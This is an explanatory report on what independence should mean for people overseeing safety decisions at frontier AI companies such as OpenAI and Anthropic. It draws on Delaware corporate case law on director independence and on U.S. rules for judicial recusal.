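# What independence should mean for people overseeing frontier AI safety decisions

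## Who oversees safety decisions at frontier AI companies

A frontier AI company trains models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. The best-known examples outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Each of them repeatedly has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to sell. At some of them, people outside management have a formal role in reviewing, delaying or blocking safety decisions. These people, called safety overseers here, may sit on a board or board committee, sit on a trust that picks directors, or work for an outside testing organisation or a government. The companies generally call their overseers independent. It is less obvious than it seems what independence should require, since an overseer may have old friends at the company, savings that rise with its share price, or a career that depends on its goodwill.

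### Safety decisions and the money at stake

The most visible safety decision is whether to release a model to the public. Before that, a company may have to decide whether to continue a training run, the long computation that produces a model, after tests find a dangerous ability. It may also have to accept or reject a risk report, in which its staff describe the harm a model could do and argue that the safeguards are good enough. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist whom OpenAI chose to chair its safety committee. Kolter's worries included AI agents that leak data after reading a malicious text, help with bioweapons and cyberattacks, and the effect of chatbots on their users' mental health.

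Most of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who had no part in the sale. Economists call such harm an externality, and Anthropic based its case for unusual governance on this idea in 2023. Customers and suppliers can bargain over price and terms, but the public has no contract with an AI company, so it cannot charge the company for a risk. Meanwhile, the company earns revenue from a release immediately, and a delay gives competitors time to get ahead.

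How often safety and commercial interests conflict is debatable. Anthropic said in 2023 that they seldom do in daily business, because safety research needs frontier models to study and sales pay for the models. It expected conflict in extreme cases, such as a choice between evaluating a model carefully for catastrophic risks and being first to market. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). In her view, the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly, and she wondered whether competition would lead the companies to rethink their guardrails. The sums involved have grown. Anthropic (2026) closed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion of stock.

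### What directors owe, and to whom

A board of directors oversees a corporation, appoints its chief executive and can dismiss them. Directors owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of someone who manages something on another's behalf. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and decide attentively, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own.

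In an ordinary corporation, directors ultimately work for the stockholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that turning it down would have breached their fiduciary duties. On that view, they could not have refused it just because they thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

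A public benefit corporation (PBC) loosens that constraint. It is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' returns. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both PBCs. There is little experience with PBCs of their size. The listed PBCs that came before Anthropic include Warby Parker, which sells spectacles, and Lemonade, an insurer.

As Anthropic explained in 2023, PBC status permits directors to consider the public but gives the public no way to make them do so. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to address this by giving some of that power to a body with a purpose other than profit.

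### OpenAI's two boards and its safety committee

OpenAI has two boards. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business, and the Foundation's board alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. This arrangement dates from an October 2025 restructuring, which two state attorneys general reviewed because they supervise charities. In a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the restructuring, subject to a list of conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), published a day later, lists much the same conditions.

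One condition requires the PBC's board to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same restriction applies to members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) when they act in that role.

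This mission-only rule is much stricter than the usual PBC duty. A director who voted to release a model solely to beat a rival's launch would break it. It is harder to know how far the rule restrains directors in practice, because a director can sincerely believe that a quicker release, or the capital it brings in, serves the mission. The rule also governs a director's reasoning, which an attorney general cannot observe. An overseer's outside interests are easier to observe, which is a good part of the case for examining them.

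The SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, holds the strongest formal power of any overseer at either company. Under the California agreement, the PBC must give it, by contract, an effective right of approval over actions that bear on the safety of developing and deploying models. Risk thresholds are levels of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back. The SSC can require mitigation measures, including a halt to a release, even where the applicable thresholds would allow the release. This wide discretion gives members' friendships and investments more room to affect decisions than they would have if members only checked whether a model fell below the thresholds.

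In November 2025 the committee had four members, all directors of the nonprofit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left it the year before. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until certain mitigations were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed one, citing confidentiality. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, thought the commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, but might just as easily have no effect.

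Several people may sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC). These dual fiduciaries owe loyalty to two bodies whose interests may conflict. The California agreement addresses this through annual training and limits on board overlap. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) cannot sit on the PBC's board, and at least one other Foundation director must also be off that board within a year of the restructuring.

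OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the dismissal last. The board removed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

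### Anthropic's trust and the directors it elects

Anthropic's outside overseers are one step further removed from the product. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five seats, for trustees who hold no Anthropic equity. Its main power is that it can generally elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, through a special class of stock with no economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October 2026, describes this arrangement. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the offering closed, has the same terms. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, puts the majority at four of seven directors.

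The trustees come from backgrounds outside AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed four in office in late October, with one seat empty: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

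The trustees' influence on any particular model is indirect. According to Anthropic, they advise the board and the company's leadership. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that they also receive advance notice of certain important board actions. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), who read the company's certificate of incorporation before the offering, gave two examples in *Anthropic's corporate structure*: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Trustees who objected to a planned release would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. In early October, loops noted, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left its directors with three of six votes, and the chief executive could normally break a tie.

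Anthropic's seven co-founders hold much of the remaining power. A single special share gives them 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. This makes them a controller on those matters, meaning a person or group with enough votes or influence to direct a company. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic described related "failsafe" provisions in 2023, under which large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

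Anthropic's directors also have a different duty from OpenAI's. The prospectus says they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A director deciding on a release may therefore lawfully give weight to lost revenue, which an OpenAI director may not do. This makes improper influence at Anthropic harder to identify from outside, because a vote that favours revenue could reflect either the balancing the law requires or the director's ties.

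### Embedded evaluators, government experts and the other companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with staff-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, that it had given such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements covering METR and three other organisations. Each company negotiates its own terms. Evaluators can investigate and publish their findings, which can embarrass a company into delaying a release, but no one has announced a right for them to stop one.

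Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release by agreement with the developers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that can formally alert the European Commission if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission, which unlike the panel has enforcement powers, may then investigate and can ultimately require a company to restrict or withdraw the model.

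Much less is public about who outside management could stop a release at the other three companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and the AI divisions of Meta and SpaceX sit inside companies whose founders hold controlling votes. In each case, the main board oversees a whole conglomerate. Google DeepMind has described an internal Responsibility and Safety Council, but its own executives lead it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 gives release decisions to senior leaders of the company. Meta also has an Oversight Board of outsiders, but it reviews content decisions on the company's social networks and has no say over AI models. Most of the material for a study of independence therefore comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, simply because they have documented more of their arrangements.

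### Disinterested and independent

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it intends the LTBT to be "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". In law, a disinterested person has no personal stake in the decision, while an independent person has no ties to an interested person or company that are strong enough to sway their judgment.

A driving examiner who has bet money on whether a candidate passes is not disinterested. If she gains nothing either way but the candidate is her manager's son, she is disinterested but not independent, and the other candidates that morning would be right to want a different examiner.

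A trustee who owns no Anthropic shares lacks the most obvious stake in the company's decisions, but whether that trustee is independent depends on other facts. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI combines the two ideas in one definition. It provides for a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, who must not be employees or managers and must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. This wording covers almost any serious tie, but the agreement doesn't list disqualifying relationships, and the PBC's board decides whether its own members are independent. The agreement has no equivalent definition for the SSC.

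Social, financial and reputational dependence can each compromise an overseer's judgment. Social dependence comes from friendship, family ties or long work alongside the people they oversee. Financial dependence includes shares and fees, as well as money received indirectly through an employer, an investment fund or a university that the company supports. Reputational dependence means relying on the company, or on an earlier position, for standing, access or future work. For example, an academic whose best research needs a company's unreleased models has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if it never pays them.

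Almost everyone agrees that an overseer should not be too close to the company, but people disagree about whether a particular tie makes a particular person unsuitable. Court decisions are useful here because judges have had to settle similar disagreements. Delaware judges have ruled on whether directors could fairly decide matters that involved their friends, business partners and benefactors, and judges also have rules about when they must hand over their own cases. In these disputes, one side had reason to uncover awkward facts and the other had reason to explain them away, and the judge usually had to give written reasons. The decisions therefore show which ties people actually have and how much each one matters. However, the Delaware cases are mostly about money, and a court can often make a company's insiders pay for the losses from a tainted decision, whereas it cannot bring back a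 dangerous AI model once copies are in circulation.

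## How Delaware courts test whether a director is independent

Delaware courts assess a director's independence only after someone has sued over a particular decision, and the ruling covers that decision alone. A director may be independent for a vote on the chairman's pay but not for a vote on buying her brother's company. The outcome depends heavily on procedure, especially on which side has to prove its case and how much information it can get beforehand.

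### What a stockholder has to show

The person challenging a director's independence is usually a stockholder who brings a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf against its own directors or officers. The claim belongs to the company, so the board would normally decide whether to pursue it. The stockholder must therefore either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile because too many directors could not consider the request impartially. Many of Delaware's rulings on independence come from disputes about futility.

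Delaware courts presume that a director is independent. To overcome this presumption, a stockholder's complaint must contain specific facts that create a reasonable doubt about the director's impartiality. At this stage the stockholder cannot question anyone under oath, so the facts have to come from public filings, news reports and the limited set of company records that stockholders may inspect.

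The modern test comes from a dispute at Facebook. Its board had approved a new share structure that would have let Mark Zuckerberg transfer most of his stock and keep voting control. Facebook dropped the plan after stockholders sued, and a pension fund then tried to make the directors repay what that litigation had cost the company. Justice Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2021), in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, adopted three questions for a judge to answer about each director separately:

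1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

A director is ruled out if the answer to any of these questions is yes, and the stockholder can go ahead with the lawsuit if at least half of the board is ruled out. The pension fund's complaint did not meet that threshold, so the court affirmed its dismissal.

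Courts consider personal benefit and personal liability when deciding whether a director is disinterested, and friendships, jobs and business links when deciding whether the director is independent. These ties count only if they are material, meaning significant enough to affect that director's decision. Fees of $300,000 a year might be material to a retired academic but trivial to a billionaire, so a stockholder who cites the fees without describing the director's finances usually fails to show a lack of independence.

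Judges weigh a director's ties together. In *Delaware County Employees Retirement Fund v. Sanchez* (2015), a director had been a close friend of the company's chairman for about fifty years and earned his living at a subsidiary of a bank in which the chairman was the largest stockholder. The trial judge considered the friendship and the job separately and found neither sufficient to question the director's independence. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed because the two together raised a doubt that either alone might not have. This rule matters for safety overseers because they seldom have a single overwhelming tie to a company. An academic, for example, might have a modest research grant from the company, a former student on its staff and a few papers written with its chief scientist.

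Independence also affects how closely a court examines a decision. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest, and rarely second-guess them. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a stockholder can rebut that presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved a transaction had an interest in it or were not independent of someone who did. The court then applies a much stricter standard called entire fairness, under which the defendants normally have to prove that both the bargaining and the price were fair.

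### Why a conflicted board uses a special committee

If a controlling stockholder wants to buy out everyone else, the directors who work for that stockholder are on both sides of the deal. The board can then appoint a special committee, a group of directors with power to decide a matter in which other directors or a controller have a conflict. Its members can bargain over the price roughly as a stranger would. If they approve the deal, a court may also review it less strictly, which is a large part of the committee's appeal to the controller.

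In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994), Alcatel owned 43.3% of Lynch, dominated its board and wanted to buy the remaining shares. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a controller's deal remains subject to entire-fairness review even if an effective committee of independent directors approves it. Such approval only shifts the burden of proof to the stockholders, who must then show that the deal was unfair. The burden stayed with Alcatel because it had told the committee that it was ready to make a hostile offer at a lower price, and the court doubted that a committee negotiating under that threat had any real power to refuse.

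Controlling stockholders gained a larger legal benefit twenty years later in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide*, usually called MFW. Ronald Perelman's holding company owned about 43% of M&F Worldwide and offered to buy the rest. It said at the outset that it would proceed only if an independent committee and a majority of the shares it did not own approved. The court held that the business judgment rule applied when both protections were in place from the start, since the committee could bargain and the other stockholders could still refuse. Applying that rule usually ends the lawsuit. Stockholders therefore had reason to challenge the committee members' independence, because the controller lost the benefit without it.

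OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), like a special committee, gives a decision to people outside management. However, a stockholder can challenge a special committee's decision in court and have a judge examine each member's independence. Outsiders have no comparable hearing at which to question SSC members' ties after they approve a model.

### When a committee must prove its own independence

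A company may try to regain control of a derivative suit by appointing a special litigation committee, even after a judge has decided that the board is too conflicted to be trusted with the claim. The committee investigates whether the company should pursue the suit against its own insiders. If it thinks the suit is not worth pursuing, it asks the court to dismiss it.

*Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981) set the rules for a board committee's request to dismiss a stockholder's suit. William Maldonado, a stockholder, had sued ten of Zapata's officers and directors. Four years later the board appointed two new outside directors and made them a committee, which recommended dropping the case. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that a conflicted board could delegate this decision, but it worried that directors would sympathise with fellow directors because they might one day be defendants themselves.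 It therefore required the company to prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The stockholder may usually obtain documents and testimony on those points. Even if the company succeeds, the judge may apply their own business judgment and let the suit continue.

The stockholder's burden of showing that a director is not independent can decide a case by itself. Suppose a director and the chief executive both invested in the same vineyard eight years ago, but the record does not show how much either invested or who invited whom. A stockholder who challenges the director on this basis will lose, because a shared investment alone does not rebut the presumption of independence and the stockholder had to supply the missing details.

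Now suppose she is the only member of a special litigation committee deciding whether to drop a suit against the chief executive, and the record is the same. The company has to show that the vineyard is too small a matter to affect her. It cannot do that without the figures, so this time the stockholder wins. The Delaware Supreme Court acknowledged in *Beam v. Stewart* (2004) that the reversed burden of proof and the stockholder's better access to evidence might together determine the outcome.

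### The 2025 amendments

Delaware's legislature changed much of this in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), after decisions such as *In re Match Group* (2024) had alarmed companies and their lawyers. *Match* extended MFW's double requirement to other deals in which a controller receives something the remaining stockholders do not, and held that every committee member must be independent. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes SB 21 as an effort to restore predictability after a period of uncertainty.

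The new rules are in section 144 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. Most deals with a controller now need only one of the two protections, a committee's approval or a vote of the disinterested stockholders. Going-private deals, in which a controller buys out the remaining stockholders, still need both. The committee must have at least two members, each of whom the board has determined to be disinterested. It must have the power to negotiate and reject the deal, and must act in good faith and without gross negligence. If it meets these conditions, a court generally cannot block or undo the deal, or award damages against the directors, officers or controller, for breach of fiduciary duty.

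Section 144 uses "disinterested" more broadly than it is used here, because the statutory definition includes independence. A disinterested director must have no material interest in the transaction and no material relationship with a person who has one. The relationship may be familial, financial, professional or of any other kind, and it is material if one would reasonably expect it to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment.

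The most important change for independence is a heightened presumption for directors of companies listed on a national exchange. It protects a director if the board has found that the director meets the exchange's independence criteria and the director is not a party to the transaction. A challenger can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest or relationship. Section 144 also keeps Delaware judges' decades-old rule that a director does not lack independence merely because an interested person nominated or voted for them. At Anthropic, for example, the founders' votes for a director would not by themselves count against that director.

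Exchange criteria mainly concern ties to the company. Nasdaq's rules, for instance, exclude anyone the company has employed in the past three years and require the board to find that the director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. When a controller is on the other side of a deal, section 144 requires the board to apply the criteria as if the controller were the company. It has no such requirement for a founder or chief executive who is not a controller. A finding that a director is independent of the company can therefore produce a strong presumption that the director is independent of its founder, even if nobody has applied the exchange's criteria to the founder.

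### How the courts have received the new law

Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder of the electricity producer Clearway Energy, brought the constitutional challenge. Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* reports that he sued over a $117 million asset purchase between Clearway and its controlling stockholder. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) recorded as undisputed that a committee had approved the transaction, that Clearway's board had found the committee's members independent under New York Stock Exchange standards, and that the stockholders had not voted. Without a vote, MFW would not have protected the controller from entire-fairness review, but under SB 21 the committee's approval could be enough.

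Rutledge argued that the law unlawfully reduced the Court of Chancery's powers and retroactively took away claims that stockholders already had. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* on 27 February 2026. Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments* explains that the court rejected the jurisdiction argument because the Court of Chancery can still hear claims of disloyalty and decide whether a deal meets the statute's conditions, although it loses two remedies when the deal does. The case was about whether the legislature was allowed to pass the law, so the judgment is not evidence that exchange standards are a good measure of independence.

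A trial judge first applied the heightened presumption in June 2026, in a case about compensation for a company's chairman and other outside directors. Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, had granted $50 million in stock to William Foley, its founder and non-executive chairman, who owned 3.6% of the company. He had asked for $60 million. The compensation committee approved the smaller grant on condition that a second committee agreed, which it did after meeting with a pay consultant and getting legal advice from the company's general counsel. A stockholder then sued without first asking the board to sue.

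The board had eleven members, so the stockholder had to show that six of them could not be impartial. Foley plainly benefited from the grant, and the stockholder conceded that five of the others were independent of Foley. The stockholder therefore had to disqualify all five remaining directors. In *Ayers v. Foley*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that he had failed to do so for three of them, so she did not need to consider the other two.

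The three had served with Foley on the boards of his other companies, and two of them had collected fees for doing so over ten years. All three held small non-voting stakes in the owner of the Vegas Golden Knights ice hockey team, in which Foley had also invested. The company's board had considered the sports investments and decided that they disqualified no one. The stockholder had to supply the facts to show otherwise, but the complaint gave no details of the investment terms or the directors' financial exposure, and no reason why the fees mattered to people with successful careers. The vineyard example had similar gaps.

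Will held that the heightened presumption also applies outside the conflicted deals covered by section 144, because the legislature had expressly limited some neighbouring provisions but not this one. It therefore applies when a court decides whether asking the board to sue would be futile. She read "particularized" to mean specific, and "substantial" to mean important enough to show a disabling conflict. Many trivial facts are not enough, she wrote, because "volume alone cannot substitute for materiality".

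Will's opinion keeps the rule from *Sanchez* that the facts, "taken together", must support an inference of a material interest or relationship. Several moderate ties could still be enough in combination, although the challenger must now show more in total. Some readers, including the law firm Reed Smith, go too far in saying that each fact a challenger relies on must be material in its own right.

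The presumption did not protect the directors who had set their own pay. They were parties to that decision, so the claim against the compensation committee's members survived, and they will have to defend the amounts as fair. This is relevant to any oversight body that sets its own members' pay.

In *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*, Horvath, Siegel and Wang, lawyers at the firm Dechert, expect the ruling to extend the heightened presumption to stockholders' direct suits over deals. At the start of such a suit, a stockholder previously only had to show that the alleged lack of independence was reasonably conceivable. The effect on special litigation committees is less clear. A listed company could argue that its committee members now enjoy the presumption, which would be hard to reconcile with *Zapata*. *Ayers* concerned an ordinary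 board, so Will had no reason to decide the question.

### The objection about questionnaires

Investors objected to basing such a strong presumption on stock exchange standards. A board decides whether one of its own members meets them, and it relies largely on a questionnaire the director fills in. If the form has no question about holidays with the chief executive, or the director thinks them too minor to mention, the board may never consider them. A court will still give the board's finding considerable weight.

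SB 21 added director independence questionnaires to the list of records that stockholders can inspect, according to Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello's *New Day, New Rules*. A stockholder can therefore read the form, but will find it harder to discover what the director left out. To see emails and similar messages, the stockholder must prove a "compelling need" for them by clear and convincing evidence, which is difficult when the stockholder can only guess at what they contain.

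The legislature replied that companies need predictable rules. Under the earlier case law, a board could choose a committee carefully and learn years later that a judge thought one of its members too friendly with the controller. The deal then faced entire-fairness review, which often made a settlement cheaper than a trial. Companies could also leave Delaware, as Fidelity National Financial did when it moved its incorporation to Nevada one day after the stockholder in *Ayers* filed his suit. Potter Anderson, a law firm that defended SB 21 for the state, says supporters wanted to keep Delaware's lead as a home for corporations and the franchise revenues that come with it.

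Predictability helps people negotiating a merger, and weak challenges cost money. But a predictable rule can still classify directors as independent when they have close ties to the person they are supposed to check. The state's income from incorporations has no bearing on whether a director is impartial. The investors have the stronger argument about accuracy, but the legislature was mainly trying to solve a different problem.

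### Where the presumption could apply to safety overseers

Anthropic now meets the listing condition, since its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). According to its prospectus, it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from having a mostly independent board. The board can still find individual directors independent, and that finding triggers the heightened presumption. If *Ayers* is right, a stockholder who sued over a harmful model release would probably have to overcome the presumption for every director the board had found independent.

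Section 144's definition of a material interest is a poor fit for a lawsuit over releasing an AI model, because it excludes any benefit that goes to the company or to stockholders generally. The exclusion makes sense in a dispute between a controller and the other stockholders, since a director whose shares rise along with everyone else's has the same interest as the people she is protecting. But a release decision can set the stockholders as a group against the public. A director with a large holding in Anthropic could gain heavily from releasing a dangerous model and still be disinterested under section 144, because the other stockholders would gain too.

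OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) has no listed stock, so its directors have only the ordinary presumption. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with no stock at all, so SSC members cannot claim the heightened presumption for their work on the committee. The Delaware Code extends its general provisions on boards and committees to nonstock corporations, reading "governing body" for "board of directors", but the heightened presumption still requires listed stock. If the PBC went public, a person who sat on both boards could have the heightened presumption as a PBC director but not as a Foundation director.

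Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are trustees, not directors, so the presumption does not cover them either. Trust law has traditionally been harsher. When trustees make a deal with their own trust, a court can usually cancel it without asking whether it was fair, unless the trust's terms allowed it. But that rule is about self-dealing and would not help much with a trustee who is too close to the chief executive. Anthropic describes its trustees as independent of the company's management and investors, but no statute requires courts to presume that they are. Embedded evaluators work under contracts, and whether they count as independent depends on what those contracts require and on who is asking.

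### Which burden suits a safety overseer

Corporate law has good reasons to ordinarily presume that directors are independent. Stockholders elect directors and can replace them. Boards make so many decisions that they could hardly function if they had to prove their impartiality each time, and courts can often remedy a bad decision by awarding damages. These reasons are weaker for safety overseers, because the public can neither elect nor remove them and money would not undo a catastrophe.

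*Zapata* is the closer parallel. When an AI company appoints overseers and then cites their approval as a reason for the public to trust a release, it acts much as Zapata's board did with its two new directors. *Zapata* also puts the burden of proof on the side that has the information. Overseers know about their own investments, friendships and job prospects, while an outsider has no right to question them and often cannot see the relevant records.

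Requiring overseers to prove their independence has a serious drawback. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could announce that she had failed to do so, and in a small field it could nearly always find an old colleague or a shared grant to mention. A burden meant to protect the public would then help the company get rid of its strictest overseers. A rival company or a political opponent could use it the same way. The ordinary presumption that a director is independent guards against this, because an accuser has to produce facts that matter.

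One way to reduce the problem is for the company and the overseer to carry the burden of proof once, at appointment, by disclosing the overseer's ties and explaining why none of them is material. They would update the record when circumstances changed. After that, anyone who challenged the overseer's independence over a disclosed tie would have to show why it mattered. If an undisclosed tie came to light, the burden would return to the overseer. An evaluator could not then lose her position merely because of a grant she had disclosed at appointment, and overseers would have a strong reason to disclose every tie.

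In Delaware, a judge with no stake in the company decides whether the burden of proof has been met, even when the heightened presumption applies. At OpenAI, the PBC's board rules on its own members' independence. Moving the burden of proof to those members would make little difference if the board also decided whether they had met it.

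## How judges are disqualified for bias or its appearance

A company director whose niece is an executive at a supplier may still count as independent when the board votes on that supplier's contract. A federal judge whose niece held the same job would have to withdraw from the supplier's lawsuit, even if the two had barely spoken in years. Lawyers call this withdrawal recusal. The Constitution sets a minimum standard for when American judges must recuse themselves, and statutes and codes of conduct demand a good deal more.

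### A general test and a list

The main federal statute on disqualifying judges is section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code. Subsection (a) requires judges to withdraw from any proceeding in which their "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". Under this reasonable-observer test, a judge must withdraw if an informed outsider would doubt her impartiality, even if she sincerely believes she can be fair.

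Subsection (b) lists particular conflicts. A judge must withdraw if she:

- has a personal bias about a party, or personal knowledge of disputed facts;
- worked on the same matter as a lawyer in private practice, or practised with someone who was working on it at the time;
- advised on the case, was a material witness in it or expressed an opinion on its merits while working for the government;
- knows that she, her spouse or a minor child at home has a financial interest in the case or in a party;
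- has a close relative who is a party, a lawyer in the case, a likely witness, or an officer or director of a party.

Most of these are per se rules, under which a listed fact disqualifies a judge whether or not it would affect the judge's decision. Bias is an exception, since someone has to decide whether the judge is biased. The financial rule covers ownership "however small", with exceptions for holdings such as mutual funds.

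The list also limits the general test. It covers relatives to the third degree, which includes a niece or an uncle but not a first cousin. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a more distant relationship to a party would not by itself give reasonable grounds to question a judge's impartiality, because Congress had addressed kinship specifically and stopped at the third degree. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by three colleagues, objected that the list should not narrow the general test.

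Before 1974, the statute required a judge with a connection to a party to withdraw only if the connection made it improper, "in his opinion", for him to sit. Congress then removed those words and wrote the present test and list. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI resembles the older version because it leaves the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC) to judge its own members' ties.

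The parties to a case can waive a conflict that arises only under the general test, provided the judge first discloses it fully on the record, but they cannot waive any conflict on the list. A judge who is friends with one side's lawyer from law school can therefore explain the friendship and stay if both sides agree. If the lawyer is her daughter, she must leave the case even if both sides want her to stay. The statute makes one exception, for a judge who learns of a financial interest in a party after already spending substantial time on the case. She may sell the interest and continue if the outcome could not substantially affect it.

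### The mayor who was paid to convict

The Constitution's guarantee of due process includes a fair tribunal, but it requires recusal only in serious cases. The leading early example comes from Prohibition, when Ohio allowed village mayors to try, without a jury, people accused of possessing alcohol anywhere in the county. Mayor Pugh of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people, ran what residents called the Liquor Court. He convicted a man named Tumey, fined him $100 and ordered him held in prison until he paid.

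Pugh collected $12 in costs from Tumey and would have received nothing for an acquittal. In less than eight months he earned $696.35 from such cases on top of his salary. The village also kept a share of the fines and spent some of it on repairs and improvements. When a majority of the voters signed a petition against the arrangement, Pugh replied that he would keep the court going if the village needed the money.

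The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). Chief Justice William Howard Taft accepted that many mayors would not let $12 affect their judgment, but he thought a trial was unfair if it offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to favour one side. Ohio's lawyers pointed out that the evidence of guilt was clear and the fine was the lowest available. Taft answered that Tumey had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him.

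Pugh's fees were one problem. Another was his responsibility for the village's finances, which meant he held "two practically and seriously inconsistent positions, one partisan and the other judicial". Taft objected because liquor fines were a substantial source of income for the village. He did not object to every mayor who acted as a judge, since the small fines for breaking village ordinances were unlikely to tempt anyone.

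Someone who sits on both OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the PBC's board is in a similar position. As a PBC director she helps run a business that needs revenue, and on the committee she may have to hold back the product that would bring it in. Under the mission-only rule, she must ignore the revenue when she decides on safety. But Pugh also had a duty to try his cases fairly, and *Tumey* held that due process required more than confidence in an honourable judge.

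### The coal executive and the judicial election

The judge in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009) had no financial stake in the case. In 2002 a West Virginia jury found that Massey had defrauded Hugh Caperton and his mining companies, and awarded them $50 million. Massey's appeal would go to the state's highest court, whose justices are elected. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman and chief executive, Don Blankenship, backed a lawyer named Brent Benjamin against a sitting justice.

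Blankenship gave Benjamin's campaign $1,000, the legal maximum. He also donated almost $2.5 million to a political group that supported Benjamin, and spent just over $500,000 on advertisements and mailings. In total, he spent about $3 million, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won in 2004 with 53.3% of the vote.

Caperton asked Benjamin three times to withdraw. Benjamin refused each time, saying nobody had produced objective evidence of bias, and joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict. Two other justices then withdrew before a rehearing. One had gone on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera while the case was pending, and the other had publicly criticised Blankenship's part in the election. Benjamin, by then acting chief justice, chose their replacements, and the court overturned the verdict again by the same margin.

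The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Benjamin should have withdrawn. Kennedy, writing for the majority, said the Constitution requires recusal when "the probability of actual bias" is too high to tolerate. He did not find that Benjamin was biased or doubt his sincerity. He argued against relying on judges to examine their own motives, because they can misread those motives and because the examination is private, which leaves an appeal court little to review.

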